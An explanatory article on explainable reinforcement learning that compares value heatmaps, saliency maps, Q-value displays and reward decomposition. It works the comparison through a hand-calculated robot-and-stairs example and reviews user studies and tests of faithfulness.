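# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents to people: heatmaps, Q-value displays and experiential explanations compared

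## How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses, and what people want explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. It receives a numerical reward or penalty for what it does, without being shown the right action, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that earns the most total reward. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) give autonomous cars and assistive robots in homes and healthcare as examples of where people with no training in AI encounter such programs. Some of those people will see the machine do something odd and want to know why.

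Explainable reinforcement learning tries to answer these questions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. The explanations include coloured maps, displays of the program's own estimates, and sentences that compare the route it took with another. Knowing how the program chooses helps show what these explanations have to convey.

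### States, actions and rewards

The *agent* is the program, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes a *state* (its description of the present situation, such as a pair of coordinates or a camera image) and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and enters a new state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one point onward. An *episode* is a run with a natural end, such as one game or one trip through a maze. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Mathematicians call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

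The agent does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the total, with later rewards counting for less, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 fixes how much less:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the next move, 0.9 one move later, and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, on the sixth move. Discounting therefore favors reaching a reward sooner, even if there is no penalty for each move.

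The *Q-value*, Q(s,a), is the discounted future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The *state value*, V(s), is the discounted future reward it expects from state s. An agent that always takes its best action compares the Q-values in its current state and chooses the action with the highest one. For that agent, V(s) equals the highest Q-value in state s.

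The hard part is estimating them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières sets out, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the result of the agent's latest step (the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′) and its earlier estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. When the agent first reaches a goal worth +1, its estimate for that last step rises to 0.5. On the next attempt, the estimate for the step before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although that step earned no reward itself. In this way, the goal's influence spreads back one step at a time to the start.

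The estimates fit in a table when the environment is small, but in a large environment a neural network approximates them, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. Some algorithms learn a policy directly, along with a value estimate, so an agent does not always have Q-values to display.

### The robot and the stairs

Alabdulkarim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which an agent goes down around a wall because the upper route runs past some stairs, though the person watching expected it to go up. A toy version of this example, with invented numbers, is small enough to work out by hand.

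A robot stands at cell S. It can reach the goal in four moves by the upper route (S, A, B, C, goal) or in six by the lower route (S, D1, D2, D3, D4, D5, goal). Stairs lie beside A. Any move from A towards another cell carries a 0.2 chance of a fall, and stepping onto the stairs always causes one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, a fall gives −1, and either ends the episode. All other moves give 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

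The values follow if one works backwards from the goal:

- V(C) = 1, because the next move collects the reward.
- V(B) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- V(A) = 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.2 + 0.648 = 0.448.
- Q(S, up) = 0.9 × 0.448 = 0.403.
- Q(S, down) = 0.9⁵ = 0.590, because the lower route has no risk and its sixth move collects the reward.

At A the robot does best to press on towards B. Turning back to S carries the same risk of a fall and leaves it further from the goal, which makes that move worth only 0.225. The full set of state values is:

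| Cell | S | A | B | C | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.590 | 0.448 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |

So the robot goes down. Without the stairs, Q(S, up) would be 0.9³ = 0.729, and the robot would go up. It would also go up if the chance of a fall were below about 8.5%. An onlooker who has noticed only that the goal is four moves away going up and six going down sees the robot take the longer route and asks why it did not go up.

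### What the number leaves out

One answer is that 0.590 is more than 0.403. Alabdulkarim and colleagues grant that this kind of answer is correct but object that a user cannot easily act on it. They trace the problem to training. The value estimate reduces all future experience to one number, which is all the agent needs to act. The robot may have fallen down the stairs hundreds of times while it was learning, and each fall lowered an estimate a little without leaving any record that stairs were involved.

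Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) similarly complain in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* that a person can compare two Q-values to see how strongly the agent favours one action, but cannot see the costs and benefits behind the preference. In the toy world, the risky four-move route is worth 0.403, while a perfectly safe route would be worth 0.430 if it took nine moves and 0.387 if it took ten. Someone who sees only the 0.403 cannot tell a short dangerous path from a long safe one.

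Delayed rewards make the robot's choice even harder to explain. Its immediate reward is zero whichever way it turns at S, so the choice depends on what might have happened one move later, on a route it never took. When a program labels a photograph, whatever triggered the label must at least be somewhere in the photograph, but an onlooker can't find the reason for the robot's first move by looking at that move alone.

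Even if one could break the number into its parts, those parts might not be in terms that a person uses. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, describe an agent that crosses a grid while another actor tries to stop it. The agent works from numerical rewards and from features of its state, such as its coordinates and whether the other actor is in a neighbouring cell. It has no grounded representation of the other actor's aim, so someone has to supply the terms for an explanation that mentions it.

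### The why-not question

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. It treats why-questions as contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Van der Waa and colleagues use the usual terms, *fact* for what the agent did and *foil* for what it might have done instead. The person asking often leaves the foil unstated. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drives down road A. Asking why it did so means asking why it did not take another route. If the other route would have taken longer, the answer is that the vehicle was saving time.

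In a *why-not question*, the person names the foil by asking why the agent took one action rather than another. The robot's onlooker asked one, with "down" as the fact and "up" as the foil.

The foil narrows what an answer has to cover. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that an answer must cite a causal difference between the two cases, so it can leave out whatever they share. Both of the robot's routes end at the same goal, so mentioning the goal doesn't explain the choice. The upper route is shorter, but that counts in favour of going up. The answer therefore has to cite the remaining difference, which is the stairs.

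The foil also makes the job harder, because somebody has to work out what would have happened. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* ranks why-questions as harder than "what" and "how" questions because answering them requires undoing an event and simulating one that never took place. For a reinforcement-learning agent, this means running the foil forward in a simulator or in a learned model of the environment. "Up" names one move, but the onlooker almost certainly has the whole upper route in mind. The two readings coincide here because the robot, if forced up to A, would carry on to the goal. With a different layout it might turn back immediately, and the comparison would then be with a route that nobody had asked about.

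Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 participants short videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. Why-questions made up 9.8% of them, and 28% of the why-questions named an explicit contrast. Questions about the details of what the robot had done were more than twice as common, at 21.4%. Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each type of question. Questions about how it would handle potential difficulties ranked first, and why-questions ranked second from last.

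That is awkward for a field that puts so much effort into "why", though the study's design makes it less so. Most of the scenarios showed a robot doing an ordinary chore, and according to *Contrastive Explanation* people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what people ask when a robot takes a baffling detour. They do suggest that a robot that could answer only why-not questions would disappoint the people who live with it. Beginners might be the most disappointed, since those in the study tended towards questions about plain facts, such as what the robot had done.

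### One decision or the whole policy

An answer about the robot's choice at S is a *local* explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses that term for analyses of specific actions, and *global* for attempts to describe the agent's whole policy, for example by extracting rules or demonstrating its behaviour in carefully selected situations. "It went down because the upper route passes the stairs" is local, while "It avoids stairs unless the detour is very long" is global and would help the onlooker in a building that neither they nor the robot has seen before.

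The line between local and global explanations is not always clear. A local explanation of one move by the robot has to cover the next five moves as well, because the reward comes later. Saulières finds no agreed way of classifying these methods, and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a single action or, between the two, a particular sequence of steps.

Why-not questions are local, but people don't necessarily prefer local answers. In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people sample explanations and found that they tended to favour those about the policy over those about a single action. The survey did not test whether anyone understood the agent better. Contrastive explanations also don't always help. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared global explanations that described a policy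 in full with ones that described only how it differed from a policy the reader already knew. The full descriptions generally worked better when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. Readers of a contrastive explanation have to keep referring back to the other policy, which takes effort. An onlooker who asks the robot a why-not question is better placed, because they already have the alternative in mind.

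### Faithfulness

Suppose the robot displayed the false message "The upper corridor was blocked." The onlooker would probably accept it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what actually drives a system's choices, from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find it. They wrote about language-processing programs, but the distinction also applies to reinforcement-learning agents. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who relies on a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend.

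They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already understood the program would not need the explanation. They deny, too, that better performance by users is evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random meaningful words whenever the program is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program reached its output. This argument is relevant to every experiment that scores explanations by how well people perform with them.

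Still, Jacovi and Goldberg ask for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, rather than a pass-or-fail test, because an explanation simplifies and so always loses something. The robot example shows why this is sensible. "Q(S, down) is higher" is perfectly faithful but nearly useless to the onlooker. "It went down because of the stairs" leaves out the discounting and the probabilities, but it passes an obvious check, since the robot's choice flips when the stairs are removed.

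Few real agents operate in an environment of only ten cells, where a person can run that check by hand. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) turns the same idea into a general test, in which an evaluator uses an explanation to predict the agent's behaviour in unseen states. The paper acknowledges that the explanation itself determines the test, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get an easier one. It therefore separately scores how much decision-relevant content each explanation contains.

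### Two things called "heatmap"

The word "heatmap" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to two kinds of image. Alabdulkarim and colleagues test a *value heatmap*, a map of the environment in which each position is coloured according to its state value. For the robot, this would show the nine cells in the table above, with A the coldest. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) uses "heatmap-like" to describe a *saliency map*, a picture of the agent's input that highlights the parts that most affect its output. If the robot steered by camera, a saliency map might highlight the stairs in the camera image, or a patch of wallpaper.

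A value heatmap colours the places where the agent could be according to how good it estimates each one to be. A saliency map colours what is in front of the agent now and contains no such estimates. An experiment in which people struggle with one of these maps is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the other.

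## Heatmaps of value and saliency maps

### Colouring the floor plan

A value heatmap is easy to produce for an agent that moves around a fixed space. Alabdulkarim and colleagues query the trained agent at every position on the map, take its highest action value there, and colour the position accordingly. They did this for a simulated room with a green goal square, some blue squares that end the episode with a penalty, and purple and yellow shapes that have no effect. Values are high towards the goal and low around the blue squares, so a viewer can guess at a glance which side of the room the agent will use.

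A heatmap for the robot and the stairs could colour each cell on a scale from blue (low value) to red (high value). The lower corridor gets steadily redder from D1 to D5, and S is slightly bluer than D1. On the upper route, B and C are among the reddest cells on the map, but A, which lies between them and S, is blue, with a value of 0.448. An onlooker can see that D1 is redder than A and that the robot will therefore go down. Looking for the reddest neighbour works at S because neither move from there carries a reward or penalty and neither can fail. Where moves do carry rewards or penalties, the agent adds them to the value of the next cell, so the reddest neighbour may not be the one it chooses.

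The map shows the dip at A but not its cause. Suppose there were no stairs, and the robot instead received a reward of −0.362 every time it left A. The value of A would be −0.362 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.448, as before, and every other cell would also keep its value, so the two buildings would have identical heatmaps. Someone who can see stairs drawn on the floor plan may well guess the reason, but then the drawing explains the choice, and the colours only show where to look on it.

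The map shows only the value of each cell's best action, so the 0.403 for going up from S does not appear. Discounting also makes cells far from the goal look alike. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cell thirty moves away is worth 0.047 and one thirty-one moves away is worth 0.042, a difference too small to see in the colours. Alabdulkarim and colleagues add that an agent gets less practice in states that matter less for reaching the reward, so its estimates there are more prone to error. The map does not mark these estimates as less reliable.

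A more basic limit is that one colour per position only makes sense if the position alone determines the value. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe a hypothetical coffee-making robot that earns rewards for getting a clean mug, hot milk and coffee. The spot in front of the cupboard is valuable while the robot has no mug, and much less valuable once it has one. Showing this would take one map for "no mug" and another for "mug", and ten such yes-or-no conditions would take 1,024 maps. In Pac-Man, the value of a corridor changes whenever a ghost moves. An agent that plays chess has no location to map. The format therefore suits small, static worlds best. Even in the simple room described above, 37% of the people who received a heatmap did not find it useful.

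### Making a saliency map

Saliency maps don't need a floor plan because they colour the agent's input. Some methods do this with gradients, which measure how the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others trace the output back through the network layer by layer. The most common approach in the studies discussed here is *perturbation*, which means altering part of the input and observing how the output changes.

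Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced an influential version for agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the current frame and record its output.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame, leaving earlier frames as they were.
3. Run the network again and measure how far the output has moved.
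4. Repeat for patches all over the frame. Greydanus and colleagues sampled every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to about 256 reruns for their 80 × 80 frames.
5. Enlarge the resulting grid of scores and lay it over the frame as colour.

The score for a patch centred on pixel (i, j) is

saliency(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the original sequence of frames, and I′ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame. π is the list of raw scores the network gives the possible actions before it turns them into probabilities. Replacing π with the state value V gives a second map, calculated as ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². Greydanus and colleagues show the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

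"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" blurs patches of the image because covering them with grey squares would add new edges and colours. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain. The heatmap shows the squared change in the agent's output, which loses the direction of the change, so a bright patch could be something the agent is heading for or avoiding.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, kept the direction and replaced patches with whole objects. Their software finds each object on the screen by matching it to a stored picture, paints over it with the background colour, and computes

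w = Q(s,a) − Q(s₀,a)

where a is the chosen action and s₀ is the state without the object. A positive w means that the object raises the value of the action, as food would, and a negative w means that it lowers it, as a ghost might. Because the map consists of a few shaded objects, it is much easier to read than a cloud of pixels.

### Why this move?

Both methods can highlight things that have little to do with the action that needs explaining. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Explain Your Move* with a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it substantially changes the values of all White's moves, so both methods mark it as important. A black pawn causes a different problem because removing it makes another bishop move more attractive. This shifts the overall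 pattern of preferences, although the value of the move Stockfish chose stays the same.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to screen out both pieces. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, where â is the chosen action:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σ exp Q(s,a)

It then removes a feature to get the altered state s′ and computes the drop in the chosen action's share, Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â). If removing White's queen lowers the value of every move equally, the shares stay about the same and Δp is close to zero. Puri and colleagues call this property *specificity*.

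For *relevance*, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares among the remaining ones, and measures how much the removal reshuffles them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The two properties combine as follows:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The last line is a harmonic mean, which is low if either K or Δp is low. A feature scores highly only if removing it lowers the chosen action's value relative to the other actions without much changing the relative values of those other actions.

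The robot example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose the robot steers by camera, and hiding an object gives it exactly the values it would have if the object did not exist, which a real network does not guarantee. Hiding the stairs changes only the value of going up. Hiding the goal makes going down worth 0 and going up worth −0.18, since only the risk of a fall remains. The table applies each formula to the robot's decision at S, with the two Q-values in place of the raw action scores that Greydanus and colleagues use.

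| Hidden object | Q(S, up) | Q(S, down) | Squared change (Greydanus and colleagues) | Object saliency (Iyer and colleagues) | SARFA (Puri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 0.590 | – | – | – |
| Stairs | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Goal | −0.180 | 0 | 0.344 | 0.590 | 0.004 |

Object saliency gives the stairs a score of zero because it uses only the value of the chosen action, and the stairs don't affect the lower route. Yet they are the only reason the robot takes that route. The squared change gives the stairs a nonzero score but makes the goal more than six times as bright. Only SARFA ranks the stairs above the goal, as an answer to the onlooker's why-not question should.

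I don't think this shows that SARFA is clearly better, because its scores depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 would raise the stairs' score from 0.150 to almost 1 without changing anything the robot does. SARFA's idea of relevance can also exclude objects that people want to hear about. Removing the stairs improves the alternative to "down" but leaves the value of "down" unchanged, just as removing the black pawn improves the alternative to the bishop move but leaves that move's value unchanged. Puri and colleagues count the pawn as irrelevant for that reason, yet someone who asks "why not up?" wants to hear about this kind of object. The stairs still count as relevant in the table because the robot has only one alternative at S, so the relevance term has no other actions to compare it with.

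### What people did with the maps

Iyer and colleagues tested object saliency maps for Ms. Pac-Man on 40 participants. Participants watched a five-second clip of the agent playing and then judged whether three frames of a saliency map came from that clip. Over 20 trials, half of which were true matches, they were right 61.0% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. People could therefore connect the maps to the game, but not very reliably.

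In the harder task, participants had to predict an important move. They watched a clip that stopped just before it, then saw either three screenshots or three saliency maps of the clip's last moments. Over ten trials, the saliency group predicted correctly 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which was not a significant difference.

The two groups had equal averages but differed widely on individual trials. In one trial, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly predicted that it would go down. In another trial, the screenshot group did better. Iyer and colleagues take the equal averages as a sign that both displays are useful, since the saliency maps lacked walls and recognisable objects but showed what influenced the agent. That is possible,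 but they did not test a screenshot with a saliency map on top. They also suspect that more training would have helped the saliency group.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players fifteen puzzles, with or without a saliency map. Players solved 72.41% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps and 56.67% with no map. They solved only 40.84% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with those of Iyer and colleagues. The paper's text describes this last type as marginally better than no map, but its own numbers contradict this. A map that highlights the wrong pieces can evidently be worse than no map. But the players were looking for the best move, and a map that helps with that doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the program that produced it.

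### From a bright patch to a claim

Researchers use saliency maps too, often to support claims about what an agent has learned. In 2019, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims between them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment, and one of those experiments consisted of collecting more saliency maps.

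The paper then tested three such claims on its own agent, using rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can edit the game state. One claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, the tunnel lights up on the saliency map, and people conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. But the tunnel became less salient when the experimenters slid the wall to the left and more salient when they slid it to the right. Mirroring the whole scene did not preserve the pattern either.

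The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to where it was in the game. When the experimenters reset, randomised or froze the score, or made it count down, its saliency hardly changed, but the agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. They also tested the claim that enemies become more salient as they get closer to the player. They found no substantial relationship between distance and saliency, whether they only recorded the distances or moved the enemies.

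These results seriously undermine the claims based on the maps, but cast less doubt on the maps themselves. In Amidar, tampering with the score made the agent perform worse, so the map was reasonable to highlight it, but it could not show how the agent used the score. The Breakout map may also have been accurate about which pixels affected the network in that frame, but people added the interpretation that the agent "aims at tunnels". *Exploratory Not Explanatory* concludes that saliency maps are good for exploring but cannot establish an explanation without other evidence.

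### The case for saliency maps

Even if that conclusion is right, saliency maps have sometimes helped people find real problems. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" to the screen that revealed the expert's next move. Control agents got random hint pixels. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed that the agents given real hints relied on them.

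They also showed 31 students videos of both kinds of agent playing Breakout. Without saliency maps, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and with the maps 58.1% did. Every student saw the videos without maps first, so part of the gain could come from watching twice, but many wrote that they had changed their minds after noticing that the other agent focused on the hint pixels.

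In an example closer to everyday debugging, saliency maps of an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man poorly suggested that it was not tracking the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to examine the rewards, and they found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) combined saliency maps with experiments on behaviour. They added up the saliency within each labelled object, tracked the totals over training, and then changed the object to see whether behaviour changed. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost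 nearly all their reward at points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

The main patterns also held with three other saliency methods. This is much better evidence than a striking picture of a single frame. Scores alone would not have revealed the weakness, because QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO on the normal game. The method requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object. It also shows that the bricks' appearance affects an agent without showing how the agent uses it, the same gap that the Amidar score revealed.

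### Checking the map itself

A saliency map may also be unfaithful to the network. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five perturbation methods on four games. One of their checks scrambles the network's learned parameters, starting with the output layer, which should change a faithful map a great deal. The blur method's map changed little when they scrambled the output layer, because the method's formula mixes the changes for all the actions. When they made the formula consider only the chosen action, the map depended far more on what the network had learned.

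In their other test, they hid the whole frame and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the network's output should recover quickly. No method did well throughout. SARFA was best at finding what made the chosen action better than the alternatives, and a method that simply blacks out squares was best at finding what made the state valuable. Likewise, the stairs determine which way the robot goes, while the goal accounts for most of its expected reward.

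The results also depended on how the researchers hid the pixels. Methods that used black squares did well when the test used black too, and poorly when it used random colours. In two games, randomly generated maps explained the choice of action better than every method when the test used random colours. Switching some methods to grey or noise fixed their poor results with random colours, but they then did badly when the test used black. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide which kind of change is meaningful for their application and choose a method to match.

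Newer work has not settled how to test whether an explanation is faithful. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common test as removing the features an explanation marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. The result again depends on how the features are removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which is not specific to reinforcement learning, examines cases where two tests of faithfulness rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

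Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the underlying problem is the lack of a known right answer. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that one can trace every pixel to its cause and compute gradients through the machine. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the simplest gradient calculation gives the joystick no influence on the screen. The calculation fails because the cannon's position is a whole number that jumps from one value to the next, and a modified calculation recovers the correct link. So far they have explained only the console, whose workings they already knew, and have not yet tried the method on an agent that learned to play.

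## Q-value displays, whole and split by type of reward

### One number per action

A *Q-value display* shows an agent's value estimates as numbers or bars, for single actions or whole routes. The simplest one lists the value of each action available at S: 0.403 for up, which the heatmap leaves out, and 0.590 for down.

If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this display can't contradict its choice, because the agent chooses by comparing the same two numbers. But the numbers have no unit. Multiplying every reward by 100 would turn them into 40.3 and 59.0 without changing the choice. An agent that receives a small penalty for every move can also have negative values for all its actions and still be doing well. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, imagine a robot that explains a left turn by citing a Q-value of −0.181. That could well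 be the highest value available, but it means nothing to someone who doesn't know the reward function. They point out that Q-values have a meaning in terms of rewards but not necessarily in terms of the task, which is what the onlooker cares about.

### Averages along a route

A display can also cover the whole route that an onlooker has in mind. Alabdulkarim and colleagues showed one group of participants a display of this kind, made by simulating the agent's route and the onlooker's alternative, then averaging the agent's value estimates along each. In their example, the "Q average" is 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. The scale of these numbers is unclear, because reaching the goal in that environment gives a reward of at most 1 and ends the episode, so no accurate estimate could exceed 1.

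Averaging causes a worse problem than the odd scale. For the robot, the average over the cells after the first move is

up: (0.448 + 0.900 + 1) / 3 = 0.783

down: (0.656 + 0.729 + 0.810 + 0.900 + 1) / 5 = 0.819

Down has the higher average, which fits what the robot does. If the chance of a fall on the stairs is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the value of A rises to 0.629 and Q(S, up) to 0.566. The robot still goes down, because Q(S, down) is higher, at 0.590. But the average for the upper route is now (0.629 + 0.900 + 1) / 3 = 0.843, against 0.819 for the lower one, so an onlooker who asks why the robot didn't go up would learn that up has the better score.

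This happens because the choice at S depends only on the value of the first cell on each route, which already accounts for everything that follows. The average also includes the values of later cells. On the upper route, B and C come after the danger, so their high values apply only to a robot that has already got past the stairs. The display contradicts the robot's choice whenever the chance of a fall is between about 8.5% and 14%. With the original stairs, the upper route's average also drops from 0.783 to 0.448 if the simulated robot happens to fall at A, because the route then consists of A alone.

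In a second experiment, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and replaced the average with the value of the state at the end of each option. For example, getting wood from a sparse forest had a value of 6.99, and getting it from a dense forest had a value of 5.59. This method avoids the dilution but leaves out what the agent gains, loses or risks on the way. In the robot example, both routes would have a value of 1 if each option ended in the cell next to the goal.

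### Splitting the value by type of reward

A more informative approach is to keep the different sources of reward separate from the start. Designers often build a reward function by adding up several kinds of reward and penalty, then give the agent only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward is a sum of more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth. *Reward decomposition* gives the agent the separate amounts:

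R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a)

Here c stands for a type of reward, and the sum runs over all the types. The Q-value splits in the same way, because the expected total of several rewards is the sum of their expected totals:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Each Q_c is a Q-value that counts only rewards of type c. The agent learns all of them together. One method is decomposed SARSA, which makes the following update for every type after each step:

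Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′) − Q_c(s,a) ]

This resembles the Q-learning rule, except that r_c is only the reward of type c and a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, which is the same for all types. To choose an action, the agent adds up the components and compares the totals as usual.

The robot has two types of reward, one for reaching the goal and one for falling:

| Type of reward | Up | Down | Difference in favour of down |
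|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0.007 |
| Fall | −0.180 | 0 | 0.180 |
| Total | 0.403 | 0.590 | 0.187 |

The onlooker can now see that nearly all of the difference comes from falls. They may also notice that the shorter route has no advantage in the goal row. Its goal part would be 0.729 without the stairs, but one robot in five falls and never reaches the goal, which lowers it to 0.583. The stairs therefore reduce the value of going up by 0.326 in total, of which 0.146 is in the goal row. Because reward decomposition groups value by type of reward rather than by cause, the fall row understates the effect of the stairs.

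Researchers usually draw these parts as *reward bars*, with one bar per reward type for each action. Anderson and colleagues built a strategy-game agent with six reward types, such as "Enemy Fort Destroyed" and "Friendly Fort Damaged", and a separate neural network for each. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* used bars for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the rightmost lane to explain agents driving on a simulated motorway.

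Bars can also show priorities that a list of the rewards would hide. In the version of Pac-Man used in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a normal pill is worth 1, a power pill 5, and a blue ghost at least 20. An agent trained on these rewards without extra weighting concentrated on normal pills because the maze has so many of them. Someone who read only the reward function would probably guess that the agent hunts ghosts. A Q_c adds up the rewards from all the pills the agent expects to eat, so it reflects their number.

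### Cutting the list of reasons

Six or ten bars for each action are a lot to compare. Juozapaitis and colleagues first reduce them to one bar per type by subtracting the components of the alternative a₂ from those of the chosen action a₁:

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

A positive Δ_c is a reason for the choice, and a negative one is a reason against it. They then select the most important reasons, which they call a *minimal sufficient explanation*:

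1. Add up the sizes of all the negative reasons. This is the total disadvantage, d.
2. Take the positive reasons from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d. These are the critical advantages.
3. Add up the critical advantages except the smallest. Call the result v.
4. Take the negative reasons from largest to smallest until their combined size exceeds v. These are the critical disadvantages.

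Suppose an action has advantages worth 6, 3 and 1 and disadvantages worth 5, 2 and 0.5. The disadvantages total 7.5. The advantage worth 6 isn't enough to outweigh them, but adding the one worth 3 brings the total to 9, which is. Leaving out the 3 gives v = 6, and the disadvantages worth 5 and 2 together exceed that. The explanation therefore lists four of the six reasons: the two advantages that are enough to justify the choice, and the two disadvantages that show why both advantages are needed.

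This works well for the robot when the chance of falling is 0.1. The goal part is 0.656 for going up and 0.590 for going down, and the fall part is −0.09 for up and 0 for down. Going down is better by 0.09 on falls and worse by 0.066 on the goal, so the explanation includes both: going up would bring more goal reward on average, but the danger of falling outweighs this.

With the original fall chance of 0.2, down is better for both types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both lists empty in such a case, which indicates that the chosen action is better in every respect. That is true but would not help an onlooker who asked for a reason. Their formula, read strictly, requires the advantages to exceed d even when d is zero, so it would select the largest advantage, which for the robot is the fall. Listing it seems more useful than leaving the lists empty.

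### What each bar predicts

The components add up to a correct Q-value only if they all describe the same future behaviour. Whether they do depends on the learning algorithm's rule for picking the next action a′ in the update.

Decomposed SARSA learns from the actions the agent takes during training, including random ones it takes to explore. These random actions affect the estimates, even though the agent stops exploring after training. Anderson and colleagues found that their agent's bars showed large penalties for damaging friendly units, even for actions that attacked enemies. The trained agent attacked its own side only when it had no other option, and they traced the penalties to random attacks during training. Similarly, a robot that explored would sometimes step from A straight onto the stairs, so the fall bar for going up would exaggerate the danger to the trained robot.

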